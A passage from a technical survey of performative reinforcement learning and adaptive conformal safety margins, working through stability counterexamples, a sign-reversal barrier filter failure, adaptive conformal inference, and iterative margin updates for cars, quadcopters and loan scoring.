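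Under this simple pattern, three weeks of data are enough to estimate where the rate will level off. The increase from week two to week three (0.32 points before rounding) is 0.8 times the previous increase (0.40). If every later increase is also 0.8 times the one before it, the rate will rise another 1.28 points and level off at 3%. Real increases would be noisy, and measuring rare events would take a very large number of trips, but a rate that is still climbing under an unchanged policy is a good reason not to approve the policy yet.

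Rank and colleagues calculate how long to wait when the learner is a policy rather than a predictor. If the environment's distance from its final state falls to 80% of its previous value each round, it takes 21 rounds to reach 1% of the starting distance. If it falls to 50% each round, it takes seven. They compare three ways of retraining: after every round; after several rounds, using only the last round's data; and after several rounds, using data from all of them but giving more weight to recent data. The third uses a larger sample, and the older data do little harm if the environment changes slowly.

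They tested these methods in a version of the grid world where the overriding agent moves only part of the way to its new best response each round. The method with mixed data settled fastest, whether the agent covered 50% or 15% of the distance per round. They compared each run with its own average over its last ten rounds, so the experiment measured how quickly the visits stopped changing, not whether they were safe.

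Mixing data is riskier for a monitor that has to estimate harm. With three rounds and the growth factor of 1.1 used in most of these tests, the rounds contribute 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. Weighting the near misses above in these proportions gives an average of 1.4%, which is below the 1.5% limit even though the latest week is already above it.

Some groups also adapt before others. Brown and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants in each of three groups that learned of new scoring rules at different speeds. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest, or 2.09% when the bank waited for everyone to catch up before retraining. An average over all groups can hide such differences while they last. Brown and colleagues also warn that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed response rule exists or how sensitive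 it is.

### Local and global stability

Many environments won't respond smoothly. For prediction, mixtures from no-regret algorithms made that harmless, but in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Mandal shows that mixtures of policies don't give the same protection when actions have consequences over many steps.

The difference comes from an identity for comparing two policies in one environment:

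V(π′; π) − V(π; π) = Σ_s d′(s) · g(s) / (1 − γ)

Here g(s) is the gain from following π′ for one step in state s and π from then on. The weight d′(s) is the share of time that the new policy π′ would spend in state s. A mixture is globally stable if no π′ has a positive total weighted gain, averaged over the policies in the mixture. It is locally stable if the same holds with d′(s) replaced by d(s), the share of time that the deployed policy spends in s.

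Local stability can badly misjudge a policy that visits different states, though it is the natural thing to check because logs from the deployed policy give us d(s). Suppose the deployed car enters a narrow lane on one trip in 1,000 and drives it at walking pace, which harms nobody. An update would use the lane on every trip and drive it fast, harming someone in 5% of passes. Weighted by how often the deployed car enters the lane, the faster driving adds 0.005 percentage points to the harm rate. Using the lane more often seems to add no harm, because its effect is calculated as if the car still drove the lane at walking pace. The update's true harm rate is 5%, a thousand times the estimate, even if nobody changes their behavior in response.

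Local stability needs no assumption about the environment. Mandal runs a separate no-regret learner in each state. After every round, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η · visits · estimated value) and rescales. The mixture of all the deployed policies approaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T, however abruptly the environment reacts. The number of policies may be large, though. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only after about 69,000 deployments, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10.

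### The survival chain

Global stability can be impossible. Mandal proves this with an example that the AI model Fable 5 generated. An agent goes through a chain of stages, choosing action 1 or 2 at each, and earns a reward only if it survives them all. There are two possible environments. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 fails with some fixed probability, say 20%. In environment B, the two actions swap roles. Whenever the operator deploys a policy, the environment becomes whichever of the two that policy is less likely to survive.

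In an equal mixture of two policies, one chooses action 1 with probability 50.1% at every stage and so gets environment B, while the other chooses it with probability 49.9% and so gets environment A. Both survive each stage with a probability of almost exactly 90%.

No change at a single stage helps noticeably. Action 1 is 100% safe in A and 80% safe in B, which averages 90%, and Action 2 also averages 90%. We can make the local gap as small as we like by moving the two policies closer to 50%.

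But a policy that chooses action 1 at every stage does much better on average. It always survives in A, and in B it survives ten stages with probability 0.8^10, about 11%. The average is 55%, while the mixture survives ten stages only 35% of the time. The advantage comes from being right at every stage of the same run, so it grows with the length of the chain:

| Stages | Mixture survives | "Always action 1" survives on average | Difference |
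|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 82.0% | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 points |
| 20 | 12.2% | 50.6% | 38.4 points |

Changing the mixture wouldn't help. A challenger that tosses a coin once, then always plays action 1 or always plays action 2, survives ten stages 55% of the time in either environment. Any deployed policy faces the environment in which it does worse, and its chance of survival is at most 0.9^10, or 35%, which it reaches by choosing between the actions 50–50 at each stage. The challenger therefore beats every mixture by at least 20 percentage points on average, so at least one of its two fixed policies does too.

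The environment in this example is hostile, and a tiny change in the policy is enough to flip it. Ordinary pedestrians don't try to make the agent fail, though an attacker might. The gap doesn't depend on changing dynamics, because it also appears in Mandal's second version, where the rules are fixed and another player chooses which action is safe. Anyone who shares a road with the agent and gains from its failures could be that player.

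### The remaining error

To get close to global stability, Mandal assumes a bounded transition range. In every state and after every action, the probabilities under any deployed policy must differ from those of a single reference rule P̄ by at most ε_P in total. The dynamics may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may change in any way. This assumption is weaker than finite sensitivity and easier to justify. An engineer may be able to defend the claim that no policy will change the probabilities of pedestrian behavior by more than a few percentage points, even without knowing how pedestrians respond to any particular policy.

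A version of the algorithm that leaves out the visit weights then produces a mixture whose global gap is at most

√(ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)² + γ·ε_P / (1 − γ)³

where A is now the number of actions. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the second term is 9 on a scale of 0 to 10, so the guarantee says almost nothing. It becomes useful at about ε_P = 0.001, where the term is 0.9.

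Part of this floor is unavoidable. Mandal constructs a problem with one special action among K, which is slightly better than the others when the policy uses it less than half the time and slightly worse otherwise. An algorithm given at most K/(24·ε_P²) trips can't reliably find that action, and for some choice of the special action the expected gap is at least γ·ε_P/(8(1 − γ)). With 20 actions and the numbers above, this lower bound is 0.011 and applies to any algorithm given fewer than about 8,300 trips. The argument no longer applies with unlimited data, but the survival chain still rules out a gap below the order of ε_P². The unavoidable error is therefore between a very small number and 9, and nobody has yet narrowed that range.

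### Searching for the optimal policy

All the methods above are designed to find stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang, presents the first algorithm that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

Computing how the value changes with the policy would require knowing how people respond, so the algorithm measures the change directly:

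1. Pick a random direction and deploy two policies, one shifted slightly in that direction and one shifted slightly the opposite way.
2. Measure the value of each in the environment it produces. The difference gives the slope of V(π; π) in that direction.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results into an estimate of the full slope.
4. Move part of the way towards the policy that this slope favours most, and start again.

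Such a search could get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly. If the bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's response, every point where the slope is zero is a global optimum. In their simulation, the method reached higher performative values than repeated retraining, whether or not the bonus was counted.

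The condition on the response is strict. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the formula can hold only if the sensitivity of the dynamics is below about 7 in 10 million, even in the most favourable case. Above that, no bonus is strong enough, because strengthening the bonus also increases the terms that counteract it.

The number of deployments is another obstacle. For a tolerance of τ, the method needs on the order of 1/τ⁴ evaluations, so halving the tolerance multiplies that number by 16. A tolerance of 0.1 requires 10,000 evaluations, ignoring constant factors. If the environment needed 21 weeks to adapt to each policy, 10,000 evaluations in one city would take about 4,000 years. Many cities could share the work, but only if they all respond in the same way and don't influence each other.

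The worst assumption for safety is that every policy visits every state at least some minimum share of the time. If a collision is one of the states, no policy can avoid it. Similarly, the entropy bonus makes the optimal policy take every available action with some positive probability, including accelerating towards a pedestrian. A shield could remove such actions beforehand, but each policy the search deploys can change the dynamics and make the shield's model of them outdated.

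## How a sound margin can fail once it is used

A safety margin that is exactly right for the policy that produced the data can be wrong for a new policy built using that margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove this in their 2026 paper on barrier functions, with an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A filter that pushes the wrong way

The state is a single number x, the distance from a boundary that the system must not cross, so the system is safe while x is zero or more. In the engineers' model, x changes at the rate u, the control action, and a positive u moves the system away from the boundary. In reality, x changes at the rate

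−(1 + x)·u

so a positive u moves it towards the boundary. Drivers meet a similar reversal when they first back up with a trailer: turning the wheel left sends the trailer right.

To measure the model's error, the engineers start the system at random points between 0 and 1 and hold u at −0.3 for two seconds. The model predicts that x will fall, but x rises, so every run is safe. The predicted and true rates differ by 0.3·(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the run. For a run that starts at x₀, the largest error is

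0.3 · (1 + (1 + x₀)·e^0.6)

The error of a run ranges from 0.85 for x₀ = 0 to 1.39 for x₀ = 1. At a tolerance of 10%, the margin r is the error of a run that starts at x₀ = 0.9, about 1.34. This is the exact quantile, so it has no sampling error.

The engineers now put this margin into a safety filter with a decay rate c of 0.5. The barrier function is x itself, so the filter requires

u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34

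The proposed action of −0.3 fails this test at every starting point. The filter replaces it with the closest action that passes, u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which is positive.

| | Calibration, u = −0.3 | With the filter, r = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change according to the model | −0.3 | +0.84 to +1.34 |
| True rate of change while safe | +0.30 to +1.09 | −1.34 to −1.69 |
| Largest model error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
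| Runs that leave the safe set | None | All, within 0.63 seconds |

The theorem behind the margin is still correct, but it applies only to a fixed policy that both produces the data and satisfies the filter's condition with the margin calculated from those data. Holding u at −0.3 satisfies that condition only when x is at least 3.28, and every calibration run ends with x below 2.65, so the theorem does not apply here.

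### Why a wider margin makes it worse

The model's error is always (2 + x) times as large as the action. Each extra unit of margin makes the filter require an extra unit of action, which adds at least two units of error. If the engineers recalibrated after every deployment, the margin would grow from 1.34 to 2.73, then 6.6, then 17.9.

Without a margin, the filter would keep every run safe, because it would never choose a positive action. With a margin of r, it chooses a positive action wherever x is below 2r, so a margin of 0.1 sends 20% of the starting points towards the boundary, and a margin of 0.5 sends all of them.

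This model is clearly bad. It has the direction of the control backwards, and anyone who plotted the calibration runs would notice x rising when the model predicted a fall. But nothing in the procedure would have stopped the engineers from using it, because the conformal score records only the size of the error and the method is supposed to work with any model, however poor.

Milder model errors do less damage. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles that deflect its motion when it comes near. A margin calibrated once covered the largest error in only 66.8% of later runs, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after each round, with no further allowance, raised this to 87.2%. The robot still avoided every obstacle in both cases. The margin calibrated once also worked well in another test, which involved balancing a pendulum. So a margin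 that fails to cover the error doesn't always lead to harm, but engineers can no longer use it to prove safety.

### A margin that adjusts itself

The natural reply is to let the margin adapt while the system runs. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known way to do this, usually shortened to ACI. It replaces the fixed failure rate α with a working rate α_t that changes at every step. The margin at step t is the level that a share 1 − α_t of recent errors do not exceed. After each step, the software updates the working rate:

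α_{t+1} = α_t + η · (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the predicted set (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). With α at 10% and η at 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the margin. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

They prove that, after any number of steps T,

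|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (η·T)

The proof is mostly bookkeeping:

1. If α_t falls below 0, the method makes the margin infinite. An infinite margin can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the method outputs an empty set, which always misses, so α_t falls. Hence α_t always stays between −η and 1 + η.
2. Adding up all the updates shows that α_t has moved in total by η times (αT minus the number of misses).
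3. Since α_t can only move so far, the number of misses can't stray far from αT.

Starting from α₁ = 10%, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 21, however long the system runs, so 1,000 steps can include no more than 121 misses. The number can fall below the target by up to 181, because α_t has more room to rise than to fall.

The proof of ACI's bound assumes nothing about where the errors come from. They can depend on the margin, the policy or an opponent trying to cause misses. The bound therefore still holds under the feedback that invalidates the guarantee of split conformal prediction.

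ACI also works well on data that shift for outside reasons. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed near 90%, while the coverage of a method with a fixed failure rate drifted far from that level.

The guarantee covers only an average over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that a guarantee for the next step is impossible without assumptions. The next outcome could be anything, so only a set containing every possible outcome is certain to include it.

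### When no margin is wide enough

ACI's proof depends on being able to output an infinite margin. A predictor can always do this by including every possible position of the pedestrian in its prediction, but a car can't keep an infinite distance from a pedestrian.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, deal with this by adjusting the planner's caution directly, using the same kind of update. They bound the long-run average loss if the system is "eventually safe", meaning that some setting is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps, whatever the environment does. They note that such a setting isn't guaranteed to exist and that engineers need knowledge of the particular system to show that it does.

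In the sign-reversal example, no wide margin is such a setting. Once the margin is above 0.75, the error exceeds it from the start of every run, so every run counts as a miss and every update widens the margin further. The error keeps growing with the margin if the control action has no limit. Otherwise, the filter soon requires an action that the machine can't perform.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on drone recordings of people crossing a university campus. The simulated robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough for it to adapt quickly, but hit people when the step size was close to zero. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the robot, so we can't infer from this test how the controller would behave around people who do.

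### Where the misses fall

A system that misses 100 times in 1,000 steps meets a 10% target even if all 100 misses happen at dangerous moments. ACI can produce this pattern. Suppose every trip has 900 steps on open road, where the predictor is always 10 cm off, followed by 100 steps near pedestrians, where it is always one metre off. The car calculates its margin from the last 1,000 errors.

On the open road every prediction is a hit, so the working rate climbs from 10% to 55%. Near the pedestrians, each miss lowers it by 0.45 points. But the margin stays at 10 cm until the working rate falls below 10%, because only a tenth of recent errors are as large as a metre. That takes 100 misses, and by then the trip is over. The car has met its target exactly even though it missed every prediction near a pedestrian, and the same thing will happen on the next trip.

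A step size ten times as large would widen the margin after about 20 misses. But on the open road it would push the working rate past 100%, and ACI would then output empty sets, which always miss. A better remedy is to keep a separate working rate for steps near pedestrians, so that the 10% target applies to those steps alone. However, the engineers must then know in advance which moments are dangerous, and the 21 extra misses could still all happen on the first trip.

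*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives an even simpler example, a "trivial predictor" that ignores the data. For a 90% target, it outputs an infinite set nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise, so its long-run coverage exactly meets the target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) likewise warns that correct long-run coverage "does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time".

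Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, address the criticism that ACI may hit its target by alternating between margins that are too wide and too narrow. Their improved version runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and favours those that have done best recently, which keeps coverage closer to the target over short periods. They adapted it from a method for control problems, where actions affect future states, and simplified it on the grounds that actions have no such effect in their setting. When a car drives among pedestrians, however, its actions do affect what the pedestrians do next.

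The probability of a miss must vary somewhat between steps if the long-run average has to be very accurate. Over a million steps, an ideal monitor with a miss probability of exactly 10% at every step would typically have about 300 more or fewer misses than 100,000, just by chance. ACI with the settings above never allows more than 21 too many or 181 too few, so its miss probability must be below 10% at some steps and above 10% at others.

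Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that every method faces this trade-off. If the permitted deviation in the long-run share of misses shrinks faster than 1/√T, coverage at individual steps must get worse, even when the data come from one unchanging source. If it shrinks more slowly, a method can match split conformal prediction on unchanging data, up to a constant factor, and still keep its long-run guarantee on any other data. Shrinking ACI's step size over time loosens the control, but it also makes the margin slower to respond when the policy changes.

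### An alarm that learns new predictors

Engineers have already built runtime monitors on ACI. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes one for vehicles whose sensors or surroundings differ from those in training. The monitor uses the last five states to predict the next five, then calculates by how much the vehicle's distance from any obstacle will exceed the minimum allowed. ACI sets a margin for the error in this calculation, and the alarm sounds if the predicted excess is smaller than the margin. Five steps later, the monitor compares its prediction with what happened and updates the margin.

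A poor predictor would make the margin very wide and set off constant alarms, so the monitor also uses incremental learning. It saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains a new predictor for each group. While the vehicle is moving, the monitor selects the predictor that best matches the latest states.

The table gives recall (the share of real violations for which the alarm sounded) and then precision (the share of alarms that were justified).

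| Test | Split conformal | ACI | ACI with new predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car, noisy laser readings | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With the missing beams, ACI alone caught no more violations than split conformal prediction. The improvement came from the new predictors, which have no guarantee of their own. In that test, they also increased the average warning time before a violation from 3.11 to 4.75 steps.

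Lin and colleagues prove that if the alarm stays silent throughout a period, the average probability of meeting the safety requirement over that period is at least 90% minus a term that shrinks as the period gets longer. For a 200-step run, the longest in the small-car tests, the term is 10.5 points, so the guarantee is 79.5%. In the experiments, the average stayed above its bound, but safety dropped suddenly at sharp corners and other places that were hard to drive through. Lin and colleagues trained the vehicles' controllers beforehand and left to future work controllers that keep learning and so keep changing the data.

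### Counting how bad each violation is

ACI reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe, a flaw that Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call "severity-blindness". They replace err_t in the update with

err_t · (1 + w · cost)

where the cost runs from 0 (no violation) to 1 (the worst possible) and w sets how much severity counts. With w = 4 and a target of 10%, the worst violation widens the margin by 4.9 steps of size η, and a harmless miss widens it by 0.9. At each moment, the controller chooses the action that is best for its task among those whose predicted safety exceeds the margin.

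In the long run, violations occur in at most a share α of steps, and their average cost is at most α/w. The proof assumes that prediction errors are bounded and that the controller always has an action that satisfies the safety condition, even at the widest margin. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering as fallbacks. The sign-reversal example breaks one of these two assumptions, depending on whether the control action is bounded.

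In one of their four simulations, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. These are the results over 10,000 steps:

| Method | Target α | Steps with a violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACI | 10% | 5.98% | 0.0038 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 10% | 1.53% | 0.0008 |
| Standard ACI | 1% | 0.89% | 0.0002 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 1% | 0.30% | 0.0001 |

At the same target, the cost-aware version was clearly safer, though its task performance was about 7% worse at a 10% target. But standard ACI with a 1% target had fewer violations, a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the cost-aware version with a 10% target. Some of the benefit in this test may come from greater overall caution, which engineers could also get by lowering α.

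The cost-aware version's more distinctive advantage is that it recovers faster. In another simulation, the system's dynamics changed and both versions left the safe set. The cost-aware version recovered after one violation, while standard ACI had ten over the same period. Neither could prevent the first violation, because both widen the margin only after a miss.

### A guarantee for each trip or for the average

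A passenger wants to know the risk of the next trip, and most of these methods don't limit it.

| Method | What it guarantees | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal margin in a filter | A new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α | Each run | The policy that enforces the margin also produced the data |
| ACI | The share of misses approaches α | Long-run average | An infinite margin covers any outcome |
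| Lekeufack and colleagues | Average loss is at most the target | Long-run average | A cautious enough setting exists |
| Lin and colleagues | If no alarm sounds, average safety is at least about 1 − α | Long-run average | The same as for ACI |
| Wu and colleagues | Limits on how often violations occur and on their average cost | Long-run average | Errors are bounded and a safe action always exists |

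The average miss rate over steps is a poor guide to how many trips contain a miss. Suppose a car makes 100 trips of 100 steps each and misses on 10% of all steps. The 1,000 misses could fill ten trips and leave the other 90 with none, or they could be spread evenly, with ten on every trip. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore write that adaptive conformal prediction "generally fails to provide probabilistic control guarantees".

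The obvious fix is to run ACI once per trip and count the whole trip as a miss if anything goes wrong, but this can limit bad trips by keeping the car parked. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the number of bad trips can never exceed 1% of the total by more than three. If the first three trips go wrong, the working rate falls below zero and the margin becomes infinite. It stays infinite for almost a hundred trips, and the car has to stay parked for all of them.

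Long-run averages are reasonable for small, reversible harms, such as unnecessary braking. They are much less suitable when one failure can kill someone, because later caution doesn't make up for it. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that a long-run guarantee can permit a miss before the means to correct it are available. It studies limits that hold throughout deployment and measures how much larger they make the prediction sets.

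To guarantee the next trip under a new policy, engineers need to know a limit on how much the errors can grow when the policy changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues base their repair on such a limit.

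## Carrying a margin safely from one policy to the next

Suppose a car drives with a two-metre margin, and its recordings show that 1.2 metres would have been enough. Switching straight to 1.2 metres is risky, because the errors might grow. But if the engineers know that the switch can add at most 0.3 metres to any error, they can use 1.5 metres and keep their coverage. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues turned this idea into a method for planners in 2025 and extended it to barrier functions in a 2026 paper.

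The method goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting margin r₀ wide enough for any policy the car is allowed to use.
2. Drive with the policy built on the current margin and record a batch of trips.
3. Compute the score quantile q from the batch.
4. Work out how far the next policy could move the environment and add this allowance to q. The sum is the next margin.
5. Build the next policy on that margin and go back to step 2.

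Plain recalibration leaves out the allowance in step 4.

The proof that the allowance works uses a thought experiment in which the car meets the same pedestrian twice, with the same intentions and random hesitations, once under the old policy and once under the new one. The predicted path is the same both times, so if the two real paths never differ by more than 0.3 metres, the two prediction errors also differ by at most 0.3 metres. At least 90% of pedestrians have errors below q under the old policy, so at least 90% have errors below q + 0.3 under the new one. The new policy therefore meets its target without anyone having to record trips with it first, provided that the batch was not misleading and that the planner can find a plan with the new margin.

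The limit has to hold for every path, not just on average. If the average path moves 5 cm because one pedestrian in ten moves 50 cm, adding 5 cm to the margin won't cover that pedestrian. This stricter limit lets the method deal with yes-or-no harms, because a shift of 1 cm in every path needs only 1 cm of extra margin.

### The two factors in κ

The allowance depends on the next policy, which depends on the next margin, which includes the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle with two limits. Let L be the most that the car's actions change per unit of change in the margin, and let ε be the most that any pedestrian's path moves per unit of change in the actions. Their product is the closed-loop gain:

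κ = ε · L

For example, if an extra metre of margin changes the car's speed by at most 2 m/s, and each 1 m/s change in speed moves a pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, κ is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Changing the margin by one metre therefore changes the required margin by at most 0.6 metres. With barrier functions, ε limits the change in the model's largest error instead of the change in a pedestrian's path, but the product is used in the same way.

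L is finite if the planning problem is convex and has a single well-behaved solution, but keeping a distance from a pedestrian is not a convex requirement. The best path might pass in front of the pedestrian when the margin is 1.19 metres and behind when it is 1.21, and no finite L bounds such a jump. A slower version of the method avoids L. It runs the planner for many candidate margins, measures how far each resulting policy is from the current one, and keeps the smallest margin that is at least q plus ε times that distance.

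### The update

With κ, the requirement for the next margin becomes

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ · |r_{j+1} − r_j|

where r_j is the current margin and q_j is the score quantile measured while using it. If q_j is at most r_j, the margin can shrink. The last term is then κ(r_j − r_{j+1}), and moving r_{j+1} to the left-hand side gives the smallest margin allowed:

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ·r_j) / (1 + κ)

If q_j is above r_j, the margin has to grow, and the same steps give

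r_{j+1} = (q_j − κ·r_j) / (1 − κ)

We can check the first formula against a simulation with quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors. The margin started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The formula gives (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, the figure Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report. The allowance accounts for 2.51 metres of this, which is 0.6 times the 4.18 metres by which the margin shrank.

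With this κ, a shrinking margin moves 62.5% of the way to q, while a growing margin moves two and a half times the distance to q. If the margin is 1 metre and q turns out to be 1.2, the next margin is 1.5 metres. The margin has to overshoot q because widening it also changes the policy, which may increase the errors again. The overshoot grows without limit as κ approaches 1. When κ is 1 or more, each extra metre of margin may create a need for at least another metre, so the formula has no solution. This is the case in the sign-reversal example, where κ is at least 2.

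### When the margin settles

The update needs κ to be below 1, but the proof that the margin converges to the fixed-point margin r* needs κ below 1/3. Let e be the distance between the current margin and r*. The margin now required is within κe of r*, and the update mixes in κ times the current margin, which can contribute another κe. The distance after the update is therefore at most 2κe, divided by 1 + κ if the margin shrank and by 1 − κ if it grew. This table shows the factor by which the distance can change in one round:

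| κ | Margin shrinks | Margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 8 |

The theorem assumes the larger factor in every round, and that factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. If sampling errors shift q by at most C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*. With κ at 0.3, a sampling error of 1 cm can leave the margin 10 cm from r*.

Without sampling errors, this condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the margin starts above r*. The required margin is at most κe below r*, and the update adds back κe, so the next margin can't fall below r*. The margin then shrinks every round and converges to r* for any κ below 1.

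Each round has its own guarantee, so safety doesn't depend on convergence. But each guarantee holds with 95% confidence, and over 20 rounds the 5% chances of failure can add up to 100%. To have 95% confidence in all 20 rounds together, engineers need 99.75% confidence in each. With 1,000 recordings per round, they only have to use the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th.

### Evidence from simulations

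The strongest evidence for the allowance comes from the car-and-pedestrian simulation. Both versions of the method reduced the margin to about 0.78 units while keeping coverage at the 90% target. With plain recalibration, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds because the small errors recorded under the wide starting margin made the next margin far too narrow. Coverage recovered once the margin settled. Two margins that were calibrated only once, early on, stayed at about 0.54 units. They allowed plans that scored better on the planning objective, but their coverage also fell to near zero.

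In the quadcopter simulation, a safety filter kept one aircraft clear of the predicted paths of five others. The margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds. The aircraft's progress score rose from 1.6 to 2.68, more than under any of the three other rules. However, none of the rules led to a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other five aircraft had learned to avoid collisions during training, so they reacted little to changes in the filter.

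The margin in this test was the largest of five quantiles, one for each neighbour. This guarantees 90% coverage for each neighbour separately, but only 50% for all five together, because the five 10% failure rates can add up. Observed coverage was above 90%. To guarantee 90% coverage for all five together, engineers could score each run by its largest error across the five neighbours.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also ran the iterative update on the pendulum (κ = 0.8) and the maze (κ = 0.3). The table shows the results of the last round.

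| | No margin | Calibrated once | Plain recalibration | Iterative update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: margin | 0 | 0.5271 | 0.5272 | 0.5282 |
| Pendulum: coverage | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum: stable runs | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze: margin | 0 | 2.246 | 2.336 | 2.380 |
| Maze: coverage | – | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Maze: safe runs | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pendulum results show that a margin is needed but give almost no evidence about how to update it, since the three margins differ by about 0.2%. In the maze, only the iterative update reached the 90% target, though its runs were no safer than those with the other two margins.

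The allowance probably doesn't explain the 99.8%, because it is zero once the margin stops changing. A more likely reason is the rank of the error that sets the margin. With 200 runs per round and 95% confidence, the formula selects the 198th smallest error, so coverage should be about 99%. Plain recalibration with the same rank should end at the same margin, because there is only one r* when κ is below 1. But its margin was 2% narrower in the maze, which could be due to a different rank, sampling noise or a true gain above 0.3.

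In another simulation, too much caution kept a single quadcopter from flying through a corridor between wide columns. With a margin of 2, it tried to go around the whole course. With a margin of 0.671, calibrated once, it entered the corridor but got stuck, and its abrupt stops increased the model's errors. The iterative update found a margin that let it through while keeping the required distance.

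κ was 0.6 in both quadcopter simulations and 0.8 for the pendulum. The convergence theorem covers neither value, but the margins still settled in all three cases. This fits the argument above, because all three margins started wide and mostly had to shrink.

### Loosening a threshold in steps

Performative risk control, the method of Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to the risk itself. The operator sets a caution level λ, where a higher λ means less risk and the highest one means no risk at all. Like conformal policy control, the method starts from a safe setting and loosens it, but it also allows for people's reactions. In each round, the operator collects data under the current λ_old and moves to the lowest λ for which

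measured loss + sampling allowance + τ · (λ_old − λ) ≤ α

The measured loss is what λ would have caused on the data collected under λ_old. The last term, with its guard constant τ, covers the change in people's behaviour. If the loss distribution shifts by at most ε per unit of λ, the true risk after the move is at most

α − (τ − ε) · (λ_old − λ)

which is within the limit whenever τ is at least ε. The process stops when the next step would be smaller than a preset size. This also caps the number of rounds, so the method can divide the failure probability δ among them in advance. The resulting confidence covers the whole sequence of thresholds.

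Li and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers. A model estimated each applicant's probability of falling seriously behind on payments, and the lender automatically accepted applicants whose estimate was below a cut-off of 1 − λ. A human reviewed everyone else. In the simulation, applicants who could get under the cut-off by lowering their estimate by 0.3 did so. The loss was the share of all applicants whom the lender accepted automatically and who then fell behind. The researchers balanced the sample so that half of the applicants fell behind, and set the limit at 30%.

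They estimated ε to be at most 1.38. With τ at or above that value, the final risk stayed below the 30% limit and within about eight percentage points of it, as the theorem guarantees. The risk also stayed below the limit with τ at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, probably because applicants reacted less strongly along the path the lender took than in the worst case. A higher τ made the steps smaller and the process longer.

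A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is more relevant to rare accidents. This requires a guard ten times as large, because the whole shift might fall on that worst tenth. Li and colleagues found an ε of at most 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. They used 10,000 records per round instead of 2,000.

For a car, the setting with no risk might be to stay parked, and each step would allow slightly bolder driving. But the method never raises λ again, so if pedestrians became less careful for some unrelated reason, the operator would need a separate rule for making the car more cautious again. The margin update of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, by contrast, can widen the margin when q rises.

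### Satisfying every sampled case

In each round of Zhu and Han's performative scenario optimisation, the operator records a sample of N cases under the current decision. The operator then chooses the decision with the lowest objective value among those that would have met the safety requirement in all N cases. The method uses the sampled cases directly and needs no model of how people or attackers respond.

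The number of cases depends on how many adjustable numbers, d, the decision contains. If the problem is convex, the new decision violates the requirement in at most a share α of cases, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as

Σ C(N, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

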